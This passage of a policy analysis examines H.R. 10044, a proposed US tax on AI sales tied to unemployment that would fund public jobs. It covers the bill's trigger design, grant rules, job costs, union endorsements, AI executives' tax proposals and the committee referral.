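U-4 includes some people whom employers never hired. A graduate looking for a first job counts as unemployed, just like someone who lost a job last week. If weak hiring left 1.7 million more people looking for work, in a labor force of about 170 million, the unemployment rate would rise by about one percentage point, which could be enough to push U-4 past 5%.

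Many people whom employers turn away don't count as unemployed. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant counts as employed. Another who stayed on for a master's degree and isn't looking for a job counts as neither employed nor unemployed. In both cases, AI could have closed off the career they wanted without raising the tax.

Job losses can also escape the measure when people become self-employed, which Palagashvili has studied. She used Census Bureau data on applications to start businesses and separated out those from businesses that showed no sign of planning to hire soon. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, these applications rose 26.8% in professional services, information, education and finance, the sectors she classes as exposed to AI. In construction and wholesale trade, her comparison group, they fell 0.4%. Over the same period,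 applications from businesses more likely to hire fell 6.4% in the exposed sectors.

A household survey showed a similar pattern. Between 2022–2023 and 2025, the number of people working for themselves without employees rose 20% in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, many of whom are consultants, the share working this way grew from 5.6% to 7.0% by early 2026, while the occupation kept growing.

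Palagashvili calls these patterns descriptive and says they do not prove that AI caused the shift. Construction and wholesale trade are an imperfect comparison because both rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The data also do not show whether people chose to work alone. A consultant who leaves a firm because AI can now do a research assistant's work is probably better off, while one who starts freelancing after months of failed applications probably isn't. Both may lose the health insurance and other benefits that came with a payroll job. Because both are classified as employed, the second consultant's job loss would not count under H.R. 10044.

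The tax rate follows unemployment, but the bill would also fund research into AI's wider effects on work. According to PRIA, it would authorize $20 million a year for BLS from fiscal year 2027 through 2031, $100 million in total. BLS would have to report on lower pay, shorter hours and the growth of temporary jobs as well as unemployment.

Better data are badly needed. Palagashvili notes that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the source and definition. The Census Bureau's reported share rose from 10% to 17% that November, when it changed its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. But PRIA's summary doesn't link the new BLS reports to the tax. If the reports showed that AI was cutting pay across an industry without putting people out of work, Congress would have to pass another law to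 raise the rate.

The sponsors could have chosen a broader trigger, such as BLS's U-6 rate, which includes people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work and people who want a job but have not looked recently. U-6 would reflect cuts in hours that U-4 does not. It is several points higher, so the threshold would also have to be higher. Neither measure would change if a worker moved from a good job to a bad one with the same hours.

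### Recessions that AI did not cause

Conversely, the tax rate could rise because of unemployment that has nothing to do with AI. The headline unemployment rate stayed above 5% from May 2008 to August 2015 after the financial crisis, and again from April 2020 to August 2021 because of the pandemic. U-4 is always at least as high as the headline rate, so if the bill had been law, AI companies would have paid more than the starting rates for more than eight years in total, all before ChatGPT existed.

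Casar could reply that people need jobs whatever put them out of work. A trigger based only on AI layoffs would also require proving which layoffs AI had caused. Companies can't easily manipulate a national unemployment rate. Senator Ron Wyden's October bill on unemployment benefits also uses a general trigger. Under that bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, as Blake reports. A general trigger is easier to defend there, however, because it determines who gets help. In H.R. 10044 it determines how much one industry pays, and an AI company could fairly object if a banking crisis raised its taxes.

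The tax might not raise much more in an ordinary recession. Casar expects AI use to grow along with unemployment, which makes sense if AI is causing the unemployment. The tax rate and AI sales would then rise together. But in an ordinary recession, businesses cut their spending, and they may cut spending on AI too. If taxable sales fell from $100 billion to $80 billion, the revenue rate would have to rise from 3% to 3.75% to raise the same $3 billion. Some employers might instead turn to AI to save on wages, as Casar expects.

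Economists usually want taxes to fall in a recession, so that households and businesses have more to spend. A rate that rises with unemployment would increase the tax instead. This would do less damage if the Work Protection Administration spent the money quickly, since the extra tax would return to the economy as wages. But the tax is annual and the grants are competitive, so money from a year of high unemployment might not reach workers until the next year or later. By then the economy could be recovering, as it was within months in 2020.

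A recovery would create a different problem, because the agency would give priority to grants for permanent, full-time jobs, but the extra revenue would last only as long as high unemployment did. If the revenue rate had doubled to 6% in a slump and then returned to 3%, the same AI sales would bring in half as much, and a city that had hired teachers or care workers with the money would have to find another way to pay them. A large enough program would also cut its own funding, because each unemployed person it hired would lower U-4. At $3 billion a year that effect would be tiny, since lowering U-4 by one percentage point takes about 1.7 million hires.

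The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. That power would presumably have covered the spring of 2020, when the formula would also have called for some of its highest rates. A suspension would spare AI companies a sudden tax increase, but it would also stop new money for jobs as millions of people were losing theirs. How the Treasury used the power would depend heavily on who was in office. An administration that disliked the tax might suspend it early and restore it late, while one that supported it might read "adjust" as permission to raise the rate further.

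## The public jobs program and the response of unions

If the tax in H.R. 10044 raised $3 billion a year, grants from the Work Protection Administration would pay for about 30,000 jobs, roughly 1% of the number that the Works Progress Administration provided at its peak. AFT and AFSCME, two large unions with many members in public services, endorsed the bill.

### Who could get a grant

Casar's office says states, cities, tribes, localities, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions could receive grants. PRIA gives a similar list but omits unions and refers to "many nonprofits", which suggests some would not qualify. Unions are nonprofits, so the two lists may be consistent.

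Neither list includes private companies. This matters most for housing and infrastructure, because governments usually hire contractors for that work. A city that won a grant to build apartments might have to put carpenters on its own payroll. If it could pay a construction company instead, the Labor Department would have to check that the company's workers got the hours and benefits the bill requires.

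The grants would cover 17 fields, which according to PRIA include child care, education, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. Local news is an odd fit with the list of eligible applicants because most newspapers are businesses. They presumably could not apply for money to hire reporters, though a nonprofit newsroom could.

Applicants would compete for grants, and nobody would have a right to a job. Under a job guarantee, by contrast, the government employs anyone who wants work. *The Case for a Federal Job Guarantee Program* (Darity and Milam, 2020) called for a guarantee during the pandemic, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for "a new jobs guarantee" in a TIME article in May, as Common Dreams reported. The cost of a guarantee rises automatically with the number of people who need work. Under H.R. 10044, the tax sets the budget, so if 100,000 people applied for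 30,000 jobs, 70,000 would be turned down.

In May Casar wrote that the money should create jobs "for unemployed Americans". Neither his office nor PRIA mentions a rule requiring employers to hire people who are out of work, or requiring grants to go first to places with high unemployment. A school district could therefore use a grant to hire an aide away from a private nursery. The nursery might then hire someone unemployed, or it might manage with one fewer employee. The Works Progress Administration avoided this problem by hiring mainly people who qualified for public relief.

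### What each job would have to offer

The bill requires generous benefits for the grant jobs, but its minimum pay appears to be low. The table compares PRIA's description of these jobs with what federal law generally requires of employers.

| | Job funded by a grant | Federal law in general |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | At least 30 a week | No minimum |
| Pay | At or above the applicable minimums | $7.25 an hour |
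| Health coverage | Comparable to federal employees' plans | Large employers must offer coverage to full-time staff or risk a penalty |
| Family and medical leave | At least 12 weeks, paid | 12 weeks, unpaid, for eligible workers |

At $7.25 an hour, a 30-hour job would pay $11,310 a year. Many states have higher minimum wages, and most employers would have to pay more than the minimum to find workers. *Tariffs Won't Help US Workers*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, describes a higher-paying proposal, a resolution by Representative Ayanna Pressley for a job guarantee at $25 an hour, or $39,000 a year for the same hours.

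The official U.S. House of Representatives record lists the federal laws that the bill cites, and they fit PRIA's account. They include the laws on the minimum wage, 12 weeks of family and medical leave, and the health program for federal employees. The bill also cites the section of the National Labor Relations Act that gives workers the right to organize, which neither PRIA nor Casar's office mentions. That act does not cover state and local government employees, and Texas and North Carolina, the home states of Casar and Foushee, prohibit collective bargaining for most or all public employees. If the bill requires grant recipients to respect the right to organize, it could matter a great deal to unions in those states.

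The list does not include the Davis-Bacon Act, which requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay locally prevailing wages. The list may be incomplete, or the bill might protect construction pay in some other way. But construction unions normally insist on this rule, and they would have good reason to want it in a program that builds housing.

The benefits could cause friction at work. A long-serving city librarian might have no paid family leave while a new colleague hired with a grant gets 12 weeks. The city could raise everyone's benefits, but the grant would presumably cover only the new employee's.

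PRIA also requires a "natural person" to perform the main duties of each job. This would stop a school from taking money for tutors and spending most of it on tutoring software, but a tutor could still use AI to prepare lessons as long as the tutor did most of the teaching.

The agency could spend up to 20% of its trust fund each year on training through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job training law, starting in fiscal year 2027. That start date is no longer practical, because even if the bill became law in December 2026, the tax on AI sales would not begin until December 2027, after the fiscal year had ended.

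The agency's director would have to report on the grants and the jobs within a year of the first award and annually after that. A count of jobs would be easy to produce, but it would be more useful to know how many of the people hired had been unemployed and how many of the jobs outlasted the grant. PRIA does not mention either figure.

### How many jobs the tax would pay for

If the tax raised $3 billion and the agency spent the full 20% on training, it would have $2.4 billion left for jobs. At a full cost of $80,000 per job, that would pay for 30,000 jobs. The number of jobs depends heavily on the cost of each one. The figures below leave out the agency's running costs.

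| Full cost of a job per year | Jobs with 20% spent on training | Jobs with nothing spent on training |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| $80,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| $120,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The assumed $80,000 per job would have to cover more than salary. Suppose a care worker earns $50,000. The employer owes $3,825 in payroll tax and might pay $10,000 for the worker's health coverage. If the worker takes all 12 weeks of leave and the employer pays a substitute at the same rate, that adds about $11,500. The total is above $75,000, which leaves less than $5,000 for supervision and equipment. The extra cost of family health coverage could exceed that. Most workers would not take the full leave every year, which would lower the average cost. But construction jobs also need land, machinery and materials, so $80,000 is probably too low for them.

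These numbers are tiny compared with the unemployment that the sponsors fear. Lowering the unemployment rate by one percentage point would take 1.7 million hires, which would cost $136 billion a year at $80,000 each. If a fifth of the money still went to training, the tax would have to raise $170 billion a year. That would require a tax rate of 17% if taxable AI sales were $1 trillion, or 170% if they were $100 billion.

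The New Deal's Works Progress Administration employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in late 1938, 110 times the 30,000 in this example. That was about 6% of the labor force at the time. Employing the same share today would mean hiring about 10 million people and would cost more than $800 billion a year, before any spending on training. For a 3% tax to raise that much, taxable AI sales would have to be nearly as large as the whole US economy.

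Advocates often cite a larger number for the New Deal agency. The Common Dreams opinion piece says that it employed 8.5 million people, the total over its eight years. Many worked there for only part of that time, so peak employment is the better comparison with a program that prioritizes permanent jobs.

In the press release from Casar's office, Vanderbilt policy researcher Asad Ramzanali says that now is the time to "design, debate, and prototype" a modern version of the New Deal agency. Thirty thousand jobs would be a reasonable size for a prototype. Officials could learn which employers recruit well and what a job actually costs, and Congress could expand the program if unemployment rose. But Casar's office also promises jobs "to offset AI layoffs", and a program this size could offset layoffs at only a few large companies.

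### Which unions support the bill

AFT has about 1.8 million members, including teachers, nurses and other public service workers. AFSCME, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, has about 1.4 million. Both are on the list of supporters that Casar's office published with the bill, and AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, joined the sponsors' press call. The press release does not quote a leader of either union on why the union supports the bill.

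The unions that endorsed the bill have a fairly clear interest in it. Most of their members work for schools, hospitals, cities and states, the employers that could win grants. New classroom aides or public health workers would be potential members, and AI companies would pay the tax. This doesn't make the endorsements insincere, but a union whose members would work alongside the new employees has more to gain than one whose members are losing their jobs to AI.

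The Communications Workers of America, for example, represents call-center staff, whose work AI can increasingly do. A grant to hire child care workers would help them only if they changed occupations. Casar's list does not name the Communications Workers, the Teamsters, or the AFL-CIO, the federation to which AFT and AFSCME belong. The list is introduced with "such as", so it may be incomplete, and a union's absence from it is not evidence of opposition to the bill.

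The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute is a partner in a series of policy briefs that includes the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* and an earlier brief on strengthening unemployment insurance. Both are about federal policy in general, not H.R. 10044. Collective bargaining could give workers a say in how their employer uses AI before anyone loses a job, whereas the Work Protection Administration would mostly help people afterward.

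Union leaders who support Casar's bill may also support others. Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, praised a rival plan in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

The other organizations on Casar's list are two progressive advocacy groups, Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative welcomed the attempt to "define who should pay the cost" of AI's effects on jobs, which supports the tax more than the new agency. Sean Vitka, director of Demand Progress Action, praised Casar's understanding of AI but said nothing specific about public jobs.

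### Jobs, cash or wage insurance

Ramzanali makes the plainest case for the jobs program in the sponsors' press release: "The most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment." If AI leaves millions of people without work and there are too few vacancies, training them will not help much. A public employer can create jobs, and the public gets something for its money, such as a repaired bridge or a place in a nursery.

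Gene Sperling, the former White House economic adviser who joined the press call, developed a similar argument in November. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) complains that full employment has been "painfully missing" from the debate. He argues that a universal basic income accepts permanently higher joblessness and tries to make it bearable. He sees the same fault in newer plans for an "AI dividend", which would pay every American an equal share of the industry's gains whether or not they had lost a job. The essay is about the goal of policy in general, so his participation in the press call is clearer evidence that he supports this bill.

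Cash benefits can reach many more people than public jobs for the same money. At an illustrative $500 a week, a full year of unemployment benefits costs $26,000, so the government could support three people for the price of one $80,000 job. Senator Ron Wyden's October bill takes this approach and would double the length of benefits when unemployment jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Existing state offices pay these benefits, although many struggled badly with the number of claims in 2020.

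The difference in cost between a public job and benefits is smaller than it looks, because a care worker on $50,000 pays taxes and provides care that someone needs. A person on benefits produces nothing for the public but is free to look for a better job. The better use of money depends on how valuable the public work is and how long the person would otherwise have been unemployed. Benefits are clearly cheaper for someone who will find a job in two months, but a public job is much better value for someone who might never work again.

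Wage insurance, another alternative, pays part of the difference when a person who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. If an analyst who earned $80,000 becomes an office manager on $50,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $15,000 a year. The government could help five such people for the cost of one public job. The government has tried wage insurance on a small scale, in a program that paid up to $10,000 over two years to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade.

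Wage insurance only helps people who can find another job, so it suits an economy in which AI pushes people into worse-paid work while unemployment stays low. In that economy, H.R. 10044 would leave the tax at its lowest rates. Public jobs suit the mass unemployment that Casar warns of. Since nobody knows which is coming, there is a good case for having both, but the bill's 20% limit on training leaves no obvious room for wage insurance.

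Casar considers retraining inadequate on its own, but it is popular with the public. Common Dreams cites a June poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 85% of working-class voters supported large-scale retraining and apprenticeships for workers whose jobs AI changes. The poll does not show whether they would prefer public jobs. The Sling, a website on competition policy, takes Casar's side in a 2026 article about federal jobs programs in general. It says that promises of retraining disappointed workers who lost jobs to free trade, and argues that AI threatens so many occupations that it is unclear what to train people for. It predicts that people in government jobs will learn useful skills at work and later take them to private employers.

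### Office workers and care jobs

AI is best at work that people do on a computer, while many of the jobs in the bill involve lifting patients, looking after small children or pouring concrete. A 50-year-old accountant may not be able to do construction work and may not want to be a care aide. Home health and personal care aides also typically earn only about $35,000 a year, so an office worker who had earned $80,000 and became one would lose more than half their income.

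The bill can partly avoid this problem. Its 17 fields include education and local news, and a housing program needs people to manage budgets and apply for permits as well as people to build. A former accountant could also fill a vacancy at a school while somebody else took the care job. Total employment can grow even if displaced workers don't move straight into the new jobs, though whether they do matters a great deal to the workers themselves.

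Lippel, Miura and colleagues (2021) proposed a different answer during the pandemic, a "Digital Work Projects Administration" that would pay people to do public work online from home. It would have suited displaced office workers much better than a construction program. Five years later, AI can do a lot of the digital work that such an agency might have offered. The rule that a person must perform the main duties would reserve those jobs for people, but taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for work that a model could do for a few dollars.

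### Jobs that would have existed anyway

A grant creates a job only if the employer would not have filled it without the grant. Suppose a city employs 100 care workers and wins a grant for 20 more. If it leaves 20 of its own positions empty as people retire, it still has 100 care workers, and the federal money has in effect gone into the city's general budget.

Under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, the federal government paid for about 750,000 public service jobs at the program's peak in 1978. Economists disagreed about how many of them replaced jobs that local governments would have paid for themselves, with estimates ranging from about a fifth to nearly all. Congress tightened the rules on who could be hired, then ended the public service jobs in the early 1980s.

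If a fifth of the 30,000 jobs under H.R. 10044 replaced existing ones, the net gain would be 24,000 jobs at $100,000 each, and if half did, it would be 15,000 jobs at $160,000 each. Up to 20% of the money would go to programs under a federal training law that already forbids employers to displace current staff with trainees. PRIA describes no such rule for the jobs themselves. AFT and AFSCME would have strong reason to demand one, because their members hold many of the jobs that a city might stop funding.

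Private employers can lose workers to a public program as well. In *Large-Scale Public Hiring, Wages, and Community Outcomes*, Narayan studied the Works Progress Administration, whose pay scale varied by location. Where the agency paid more, it employed more people, but unemployment was no lower. Either the extra workers had not been unemployed before the agency hired them, or private employers cut jobs at the same time. Higher pay also made no difference to the later careers of the people the agency hired.

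Narayan's result is about the effect of paying more, and does not show that the agency as a whole failed to reduce unemployment. In 1938 the national unemployment rate was about 19% if people in emergency government jobs count as unemployed, and about 12.5% if they count as employed. The jobs made a very large difference to the people who had them, though one in eight workers still had no job. Casar writes that the agency "helped pull America out of the Great Depression", which is fair if it means that the agency was one part of the recovery.

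The finding implies that grant jobs under H.R. 10044 with good wages, federal-style health coverage and paid leave would attract people who already have work, especially in private child care and elder care, where benefits are often poor. That might force private employers to improve their jobs, which unions would welcome. But the program would do less for the unemployed unless the bill reserved some of the grant jobs for them.

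### How quickly the jobs could start

The New Deal's Civil Works Administration, a forerunner of the Works Progress Administration, hired workers directly and had more than 4 million people at work in January 1934, about two months after President Roosevelt created it. It grew that quickly partly by taking over people already on work relief. Casar cites the New Deal as proof that the government can create jobs quickly, but under his bill the agency would have to write rules, invite applications and choose among them before a city could advertise any jobs.

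A jobs program that takes too long to start can miss the crisis it is meant for. In 2020, when more than 44 million Americans had filed for unemployment benefits, Equitable Growth's *The United States needs a new Works Progress Administration* pointed to contact tracing, which was patchy across the country, as work that needed doing. A program that took two years to start would have hired contact tracers too late to be of much use. If AI causes lasting unemployment, a delay of a year or two would matter less because people would still need the jobs.

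Grants to states can create jobs quickly if the jobs are short. In 2009 and 2010, states used about $1.3 billion of federal stimulus money to place some 260,000 people in subsidized jobs, or about $5,000 per person. Many were young people working for the summer. Even at $8,000 each, to allow for inflation, $2.4 billion would pay for 300,000 such placements, ten times the number of permanent jobs in the example above. H.R. 10044 gives priority to permanent jobs, so it would offer jobs to far fewer people, but they might be able to keep them.

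## How AI companies and business groups responded

No AI company is on the list of supporters that Casar's office published with H.R. 10044. Several prominent people in the technology industry have called for taxes on AI, some in terms close to the bill's. But they were describing their own ideas, which differ from Casar's on when the tax should start, how high it should be and what the revenue should fund.

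### What companies have said about the bill

Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed AI taxes and public-ownership plans, and neither company responded. The question covered several proposals, so even a yes might not have applied to Casar's bill. The companies' silence is also weak evidence of their positions, since Casar, Foushee and Jacobs did not respond to requests for comment for the same article either, even though the bill is their own.

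The articles on the bill by Osmonbekov, Leddy and Common Dreams do not quote a position from Google, Microsoft, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce or any technology trade group. The three companies develop large models and would probably owe the tax, and the Chamber represents many businesses that would pay it indirectly through higher prices. All three articles appeared within a few weeks of the bill's introduction, and a company could have commented elsewhere or spoken to lawmakers in private. Companies also had little reason to attack a bill that three Democrats had introduced in a Republican House.

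One executive, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, did object to the general idea. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he disagreed with Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots and AI tokens, although he was "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich. He was not commenting on Casar's bill. The bill would not tax chips, which earn Nvidia most of its money, but it would tax AI companies that buy them, and those companies might then buy fewer.

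### Amodei and Anthropic

In an Axios interview on May 28, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" (discussed in the blog post *UBI*, 2025). The government would receive 3% of the revenue each time a model made money and would redistribute it, according to The Decoder. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," Amodei said, but he called the tax a reasonable solution.

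Amodei's suggestion came 14 months before Casar introduced H.R. 10044, and it closely resembles the bill's revenue calculation. A company that sold all its tokens at the market price would owe the same under either plan while unemployment stayed low. But the reports of Amodei's suggestion mention no tax on free or internal use and no increase when unemployment rises. He also didn't specify how the money would be spent, saying only that it would be "redistributed in some way".

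Amodei returned to taxes in a January 2026 essay, which Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes. He argued that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". An executive with this view could favor taxing AI and still oppose a particular bill. The essay came out seven months before Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, so it doesn't show whether Amodei would consider the bill a good version or a bad one.

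By June, Amodei and Anthropic were attaching more conditions. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework alongside the essay, with different proposals for each of three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals in Anthropic's framework | H.R. 10044 |
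|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for working-age adults, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff | Tax at or near 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, spent on public jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, then monthly payments to people who exhaust them | Higher tax rates |
| Above historical peaks | Possible taxes on AI use, capital gains or consumption; possible basic income; more public money for care and community work | Higher rates still, unless the bill caps them |

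The framework mentions a levy on AI use, measured by "tokens, compute, or revenue", only for the highest level of unemployment. Even there the levy is one of several options, and Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, therefore overstates what the company proposed. Casar's tax would already apply at 4.3%, which Huamani gives as the unemployment rate when Anthropic released the framework.

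In an earlier list of policy ideas, Anthropic had also discussed taxing automation at a milder stage of disruption, once AI had measurably cut wages and jobs. It said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

In the framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Casar describes his bill's purpose in nearly the same words, but Anthropic's statement does not necessarily mean it agrees that its fair share is 3% of revenue.

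Anthropic is closer to Casar on how to spend the money. At 10% unemployment, its framework would pay higher benefits to people who take jobs in fields such as child care, elder care, education and infrastructure, all of which the bill would also fund. At the highest level, it would put public money directly into work that AI is less likely to replace, partly so that people who want a job can have one. However, Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by reinforcing the link between income and employment, which Casar wants to preserve.

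Anthropic also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects and on policies to deal with them. A 3% tax would collect the same amount every year from a company with about $6.7 billion in AI revenue, and the government would decide how to spend the money.

### Altman and OpenAI

In its April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and exploring "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The last phrase could include a tax like Casar's, but most of these taxes fall on profits or investment gains, and OpenAI (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" on its page for the paper. Unlike a tax on profits, H.R. 10044 would cost OpenAI money while it is still unprofitable.

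Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked more about public ownership. He met Senator Bernie Sanders on June 3 (a date Semafor reported in advance), just after Sanders announced a plan for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman requested it. He told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

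According to Fortune (2026), Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan, so he had not simply given way to pressure from Sanders.

An unprofitable AI company could reasonably offer the public shares and still oppose Casar's tax, because only the tax would require cash. For example, if a company worth $500 billion had $20 billion in revenue but no profit, giving the public 5% of its shares would cost its existing owners $25 billion in value but take no cash from the company. A 3% revenue tax would cost the company $600 million in cash every year. The shares would be worth more than 40 years of that tax, but the government could not use them to pay care workers unless it sold some or the company began paying dividends.

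Altman also said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, Roll Call reported. This is awkward for the sponsors, who rely heavily on AI executives' predictions. But Altman had an interest in reassuring people, since OpenAI was moving toward selling shares to the public and its data centers were attracting local protests.

### Gates and Weinberg

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay in late August that called for taxes on AI tokens and robots. He wanted to raise money for people who lose work and to make replacing workers more expensive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Casar gives the same two reasons for his bill, and both men also make the payroll-tax argument.

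A New York Times interview with Casar that week, as reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), opened with Gates's essay and then introduced H.R. 10044 as a bill that "would create such a tax". The newspaper made that connection, which fits only half of Gates's proposal because the bill would tax foundation models but not robots. A warehouse that replaced its packers with robots running on simpler software would not owe the tax.

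Gates also has in mind a much larger change than a 2% or 3% tax. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he spoke of a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime." He would reserve some jobs for people, either permanently or for long enough to protect workers who can't realistically change careers. H.R. 10044 would require a person to do the main duties of the jobs it funds, but would let other employers automate. Gates no longer runs Microsoft, and his essay does not commit the company.

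Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, made the most specific offer. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he wrote that DuckDuckGo would support bills for such a tax and pay it, and he suggested a 10% surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens. A business that spends $1 million a year on AI would pay an extra $100,000 under his proposal, compared with about $31,000 under H.R. 10044 if its supplier passed on the whole 3% tax.

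Weinberg chose 10% to roughly match what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. Employers pay only 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, so he presumably included other taxes, such as unemployment insurance.

This surcharge could put DuckDuckGo at a disadvantage in competing with Google. DuckDuckGo would pay the surcharge on tokens it bought from other companies, while Google could run its own model in its search engine without buying any. If H.R. 10044 taxes internal use, as PRIA's summary suggests, it would treat the two companies more evenly.

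Weinberg's support comes with a condition that the bill does not meet. He wants the government to start collecting the tax immediately, hold the money in a fund reserved for helping displaced workers, and decide later what kind of help to give. He objects that every proposal he has seen specifies the spending in advance. Casar's bill does so by dedicating the tax to the Work Protection Administration.

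There is a good argument for waiting to spend the revenue. If taxable AI sales were $100 billion a year, a 10% tax would raise $50 billion in five years, which the government could spend as soon as unemployment jumped. Under H.R. 10044, much of the extra money would arrive only after unemployment had risen. But Congress would be tempted to spend a large fund on something else, and it could remove Weinberg's legal protection by changing the law.

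### Business objections and Casar's answers

The main business objections to AI taxes are that they would help China, slow the adoption of AI and tax companies that have yet to make a profit. In print, these objections come mostly from politicians, policy researchers and interviewers, and most are about AI taxes in general rather than the Act.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made the China argument to Roll Call in June, before the bill existed. If Congress taxes AI, he said, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". H.R. 10044 might also help Chinese developers because several of them publish open-weight models, and an American business that ran one on its own servers would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

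Casar replied in the interview that becoming more authoritarian, accepting national security risks or having mass unemployment "does not sound like leading the world". He compared AI to earlier technologies that had required new rules, citing child labor laws in the Industrial Revolution and nuclear nonproliferation agreements. Child labor laws are the better comparison, because governments imposed them on their own industries even when foreign competitors had no such rules. Nonproliferation agreements give his argument less support because they also bind rival countries.

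The interviewer also raised the complaint that a token tax would slow AI use and make it less efficient. Casar accepted that it would slow AI use, and said that workers need time to adapt. Amodei comes close to agreeing, writing that policy can buy time "by slowing down job loss" and that society should accept some economic inefficiency to do it. But he would use measures such as tax credits for companies that keep their staff. The government would pay for those credits, whereas AI companies and their customers would pay Casar's tax.

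The complaint about profits is the hardest for Casar to answer. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who say that "taxing resulting profits" would capture the gains from AI without harming American competitiveness. They were criticizing plans to reduce tax breaks for data centers, but their argument applies more strongly to a tax on revenue. Suppose two companies each have $10 million in AI revenue. One develops its own model and makes a $5 million profit, while the other resells access to another company's model and makes $500,000. Each would owe $300,000, which is 6% of the developer's profit and 60% of the reseller's.

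Casar prefers to tax sales because he expects AI use to follow unemployment more closely than profits do. Even if he is right, the reseller would have to raise its prices or give up most of its profit. If the bill has a revenue threshold, that would solve much of the problem.

### Campaign money and lobbying

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, began 2026 with $70 million, according to figures Common Dreams published in August. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. The figures come from AI Money Watch, a project of the advocacy group Demand Progress, whose sister organization endorsed Casar's bill.

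None of the bill's sponsors was among the five candidates on whom the committee had spent the most by early August. It spent more than $1 million on each of four Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Ritchie Torres in New York. The fifth candidate was James Kingston, a Georgia Republican, on whom it spent over $960,000. The committee also has an affiliate in Texas, Casar's home state, but that is not evidence that it spent money in his race.

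Casar told the Times that AI billionaires were trying to make Democrats "afraid to take them on", and named OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The spending on Democrats shows that the industry wanted allies in both parties. The committee's main concern is regulation, and most of this spending came before H.R. 10044 existed, so it is not evidence of a campaign against AI taxes. Sanders had raised the industry's election spending with Altman in June and got no commitment on that either.

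The industry would have good reason to spend much more if the bill looked likely to pass. At $100 billion in taxable sales, the tax would cost $3 billion a year, more than 40 times what Leading the Future had at the start of 2026.

Lobbying is harder to trace than campaign spending. Lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress, and the first reports that could list H.R. 10044 were due on October 20. A report may name a bill without stating whether the client supports it.

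## How lawmakers responded and what happened in committee

At the start of September 2026, H.R. 10044 had four supporters in the House, all Democrats, and two Republican-led committees had authority over it. Democratic leaders talked a lot about AI that fall, but mostly about regulating it. Republicans showed little interest in taxing it.

### Two committees

The Congressional Record for August 6 shows that H.R. 10044 was referred to the two committees with authority over its subject, the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Casar's office calls the Education and Workforce Committee "Education and Labor," the name Democrats use when they control the House.

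The referral gives each committee the provisions within its jurisdiction but does not list them. House rules make most of the split clear. Ways and Means writes tax law, and Education and Workforce covers labor standards, job training and labor statistics.

| Part of the bill | Committee likely to handle it |
|---|---|
| Tax on AI companies and the unemployment formula | Ways and Means |
| Trust fund | Probably both |
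| Work Protection Administration, grants and job standards | Education and Workforce |
| Job training | Education and Workforce |
| Research by the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Education and Workforce |

The U.S. House of Representatives record lists the laws that the bill cites, and most of them fit this division. One exception is the law on federal advisory committees. Its citation suggests that the bill would create an advisory panel or exempt one from the usual rules, but neither Casar's office nor PRIA mentions a panel.

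The referral lists Education and Workforce first, which makes it the lead committee even though the bill's official title begins with the tax. That helps Casar a little, because he sits on the committee and can raise the jobs program when it questions witnesses or amends other bills. But the chair decides which bills the committee takes up, and the chair was a Republican, Tim Walberg of Michigan.

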